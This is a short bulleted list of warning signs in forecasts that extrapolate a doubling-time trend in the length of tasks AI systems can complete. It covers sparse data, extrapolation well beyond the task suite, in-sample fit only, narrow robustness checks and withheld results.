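- The trend rests on a handful of systems, and removing the first or last one changes the doubling time noticeably.
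- The target is several doublings beyond the longest tasks in the suite, but the forecast uses only one trend shape.
- The main evidence for the curve is a close fit to the data the analyst used to draw it, with no test on later systems.
- The robustness checks vary minor details, such as task weights, and leave the growth rate alone.
- Outsiders can't rerun the analysis, because the developer or analyst has withheld the individual results.
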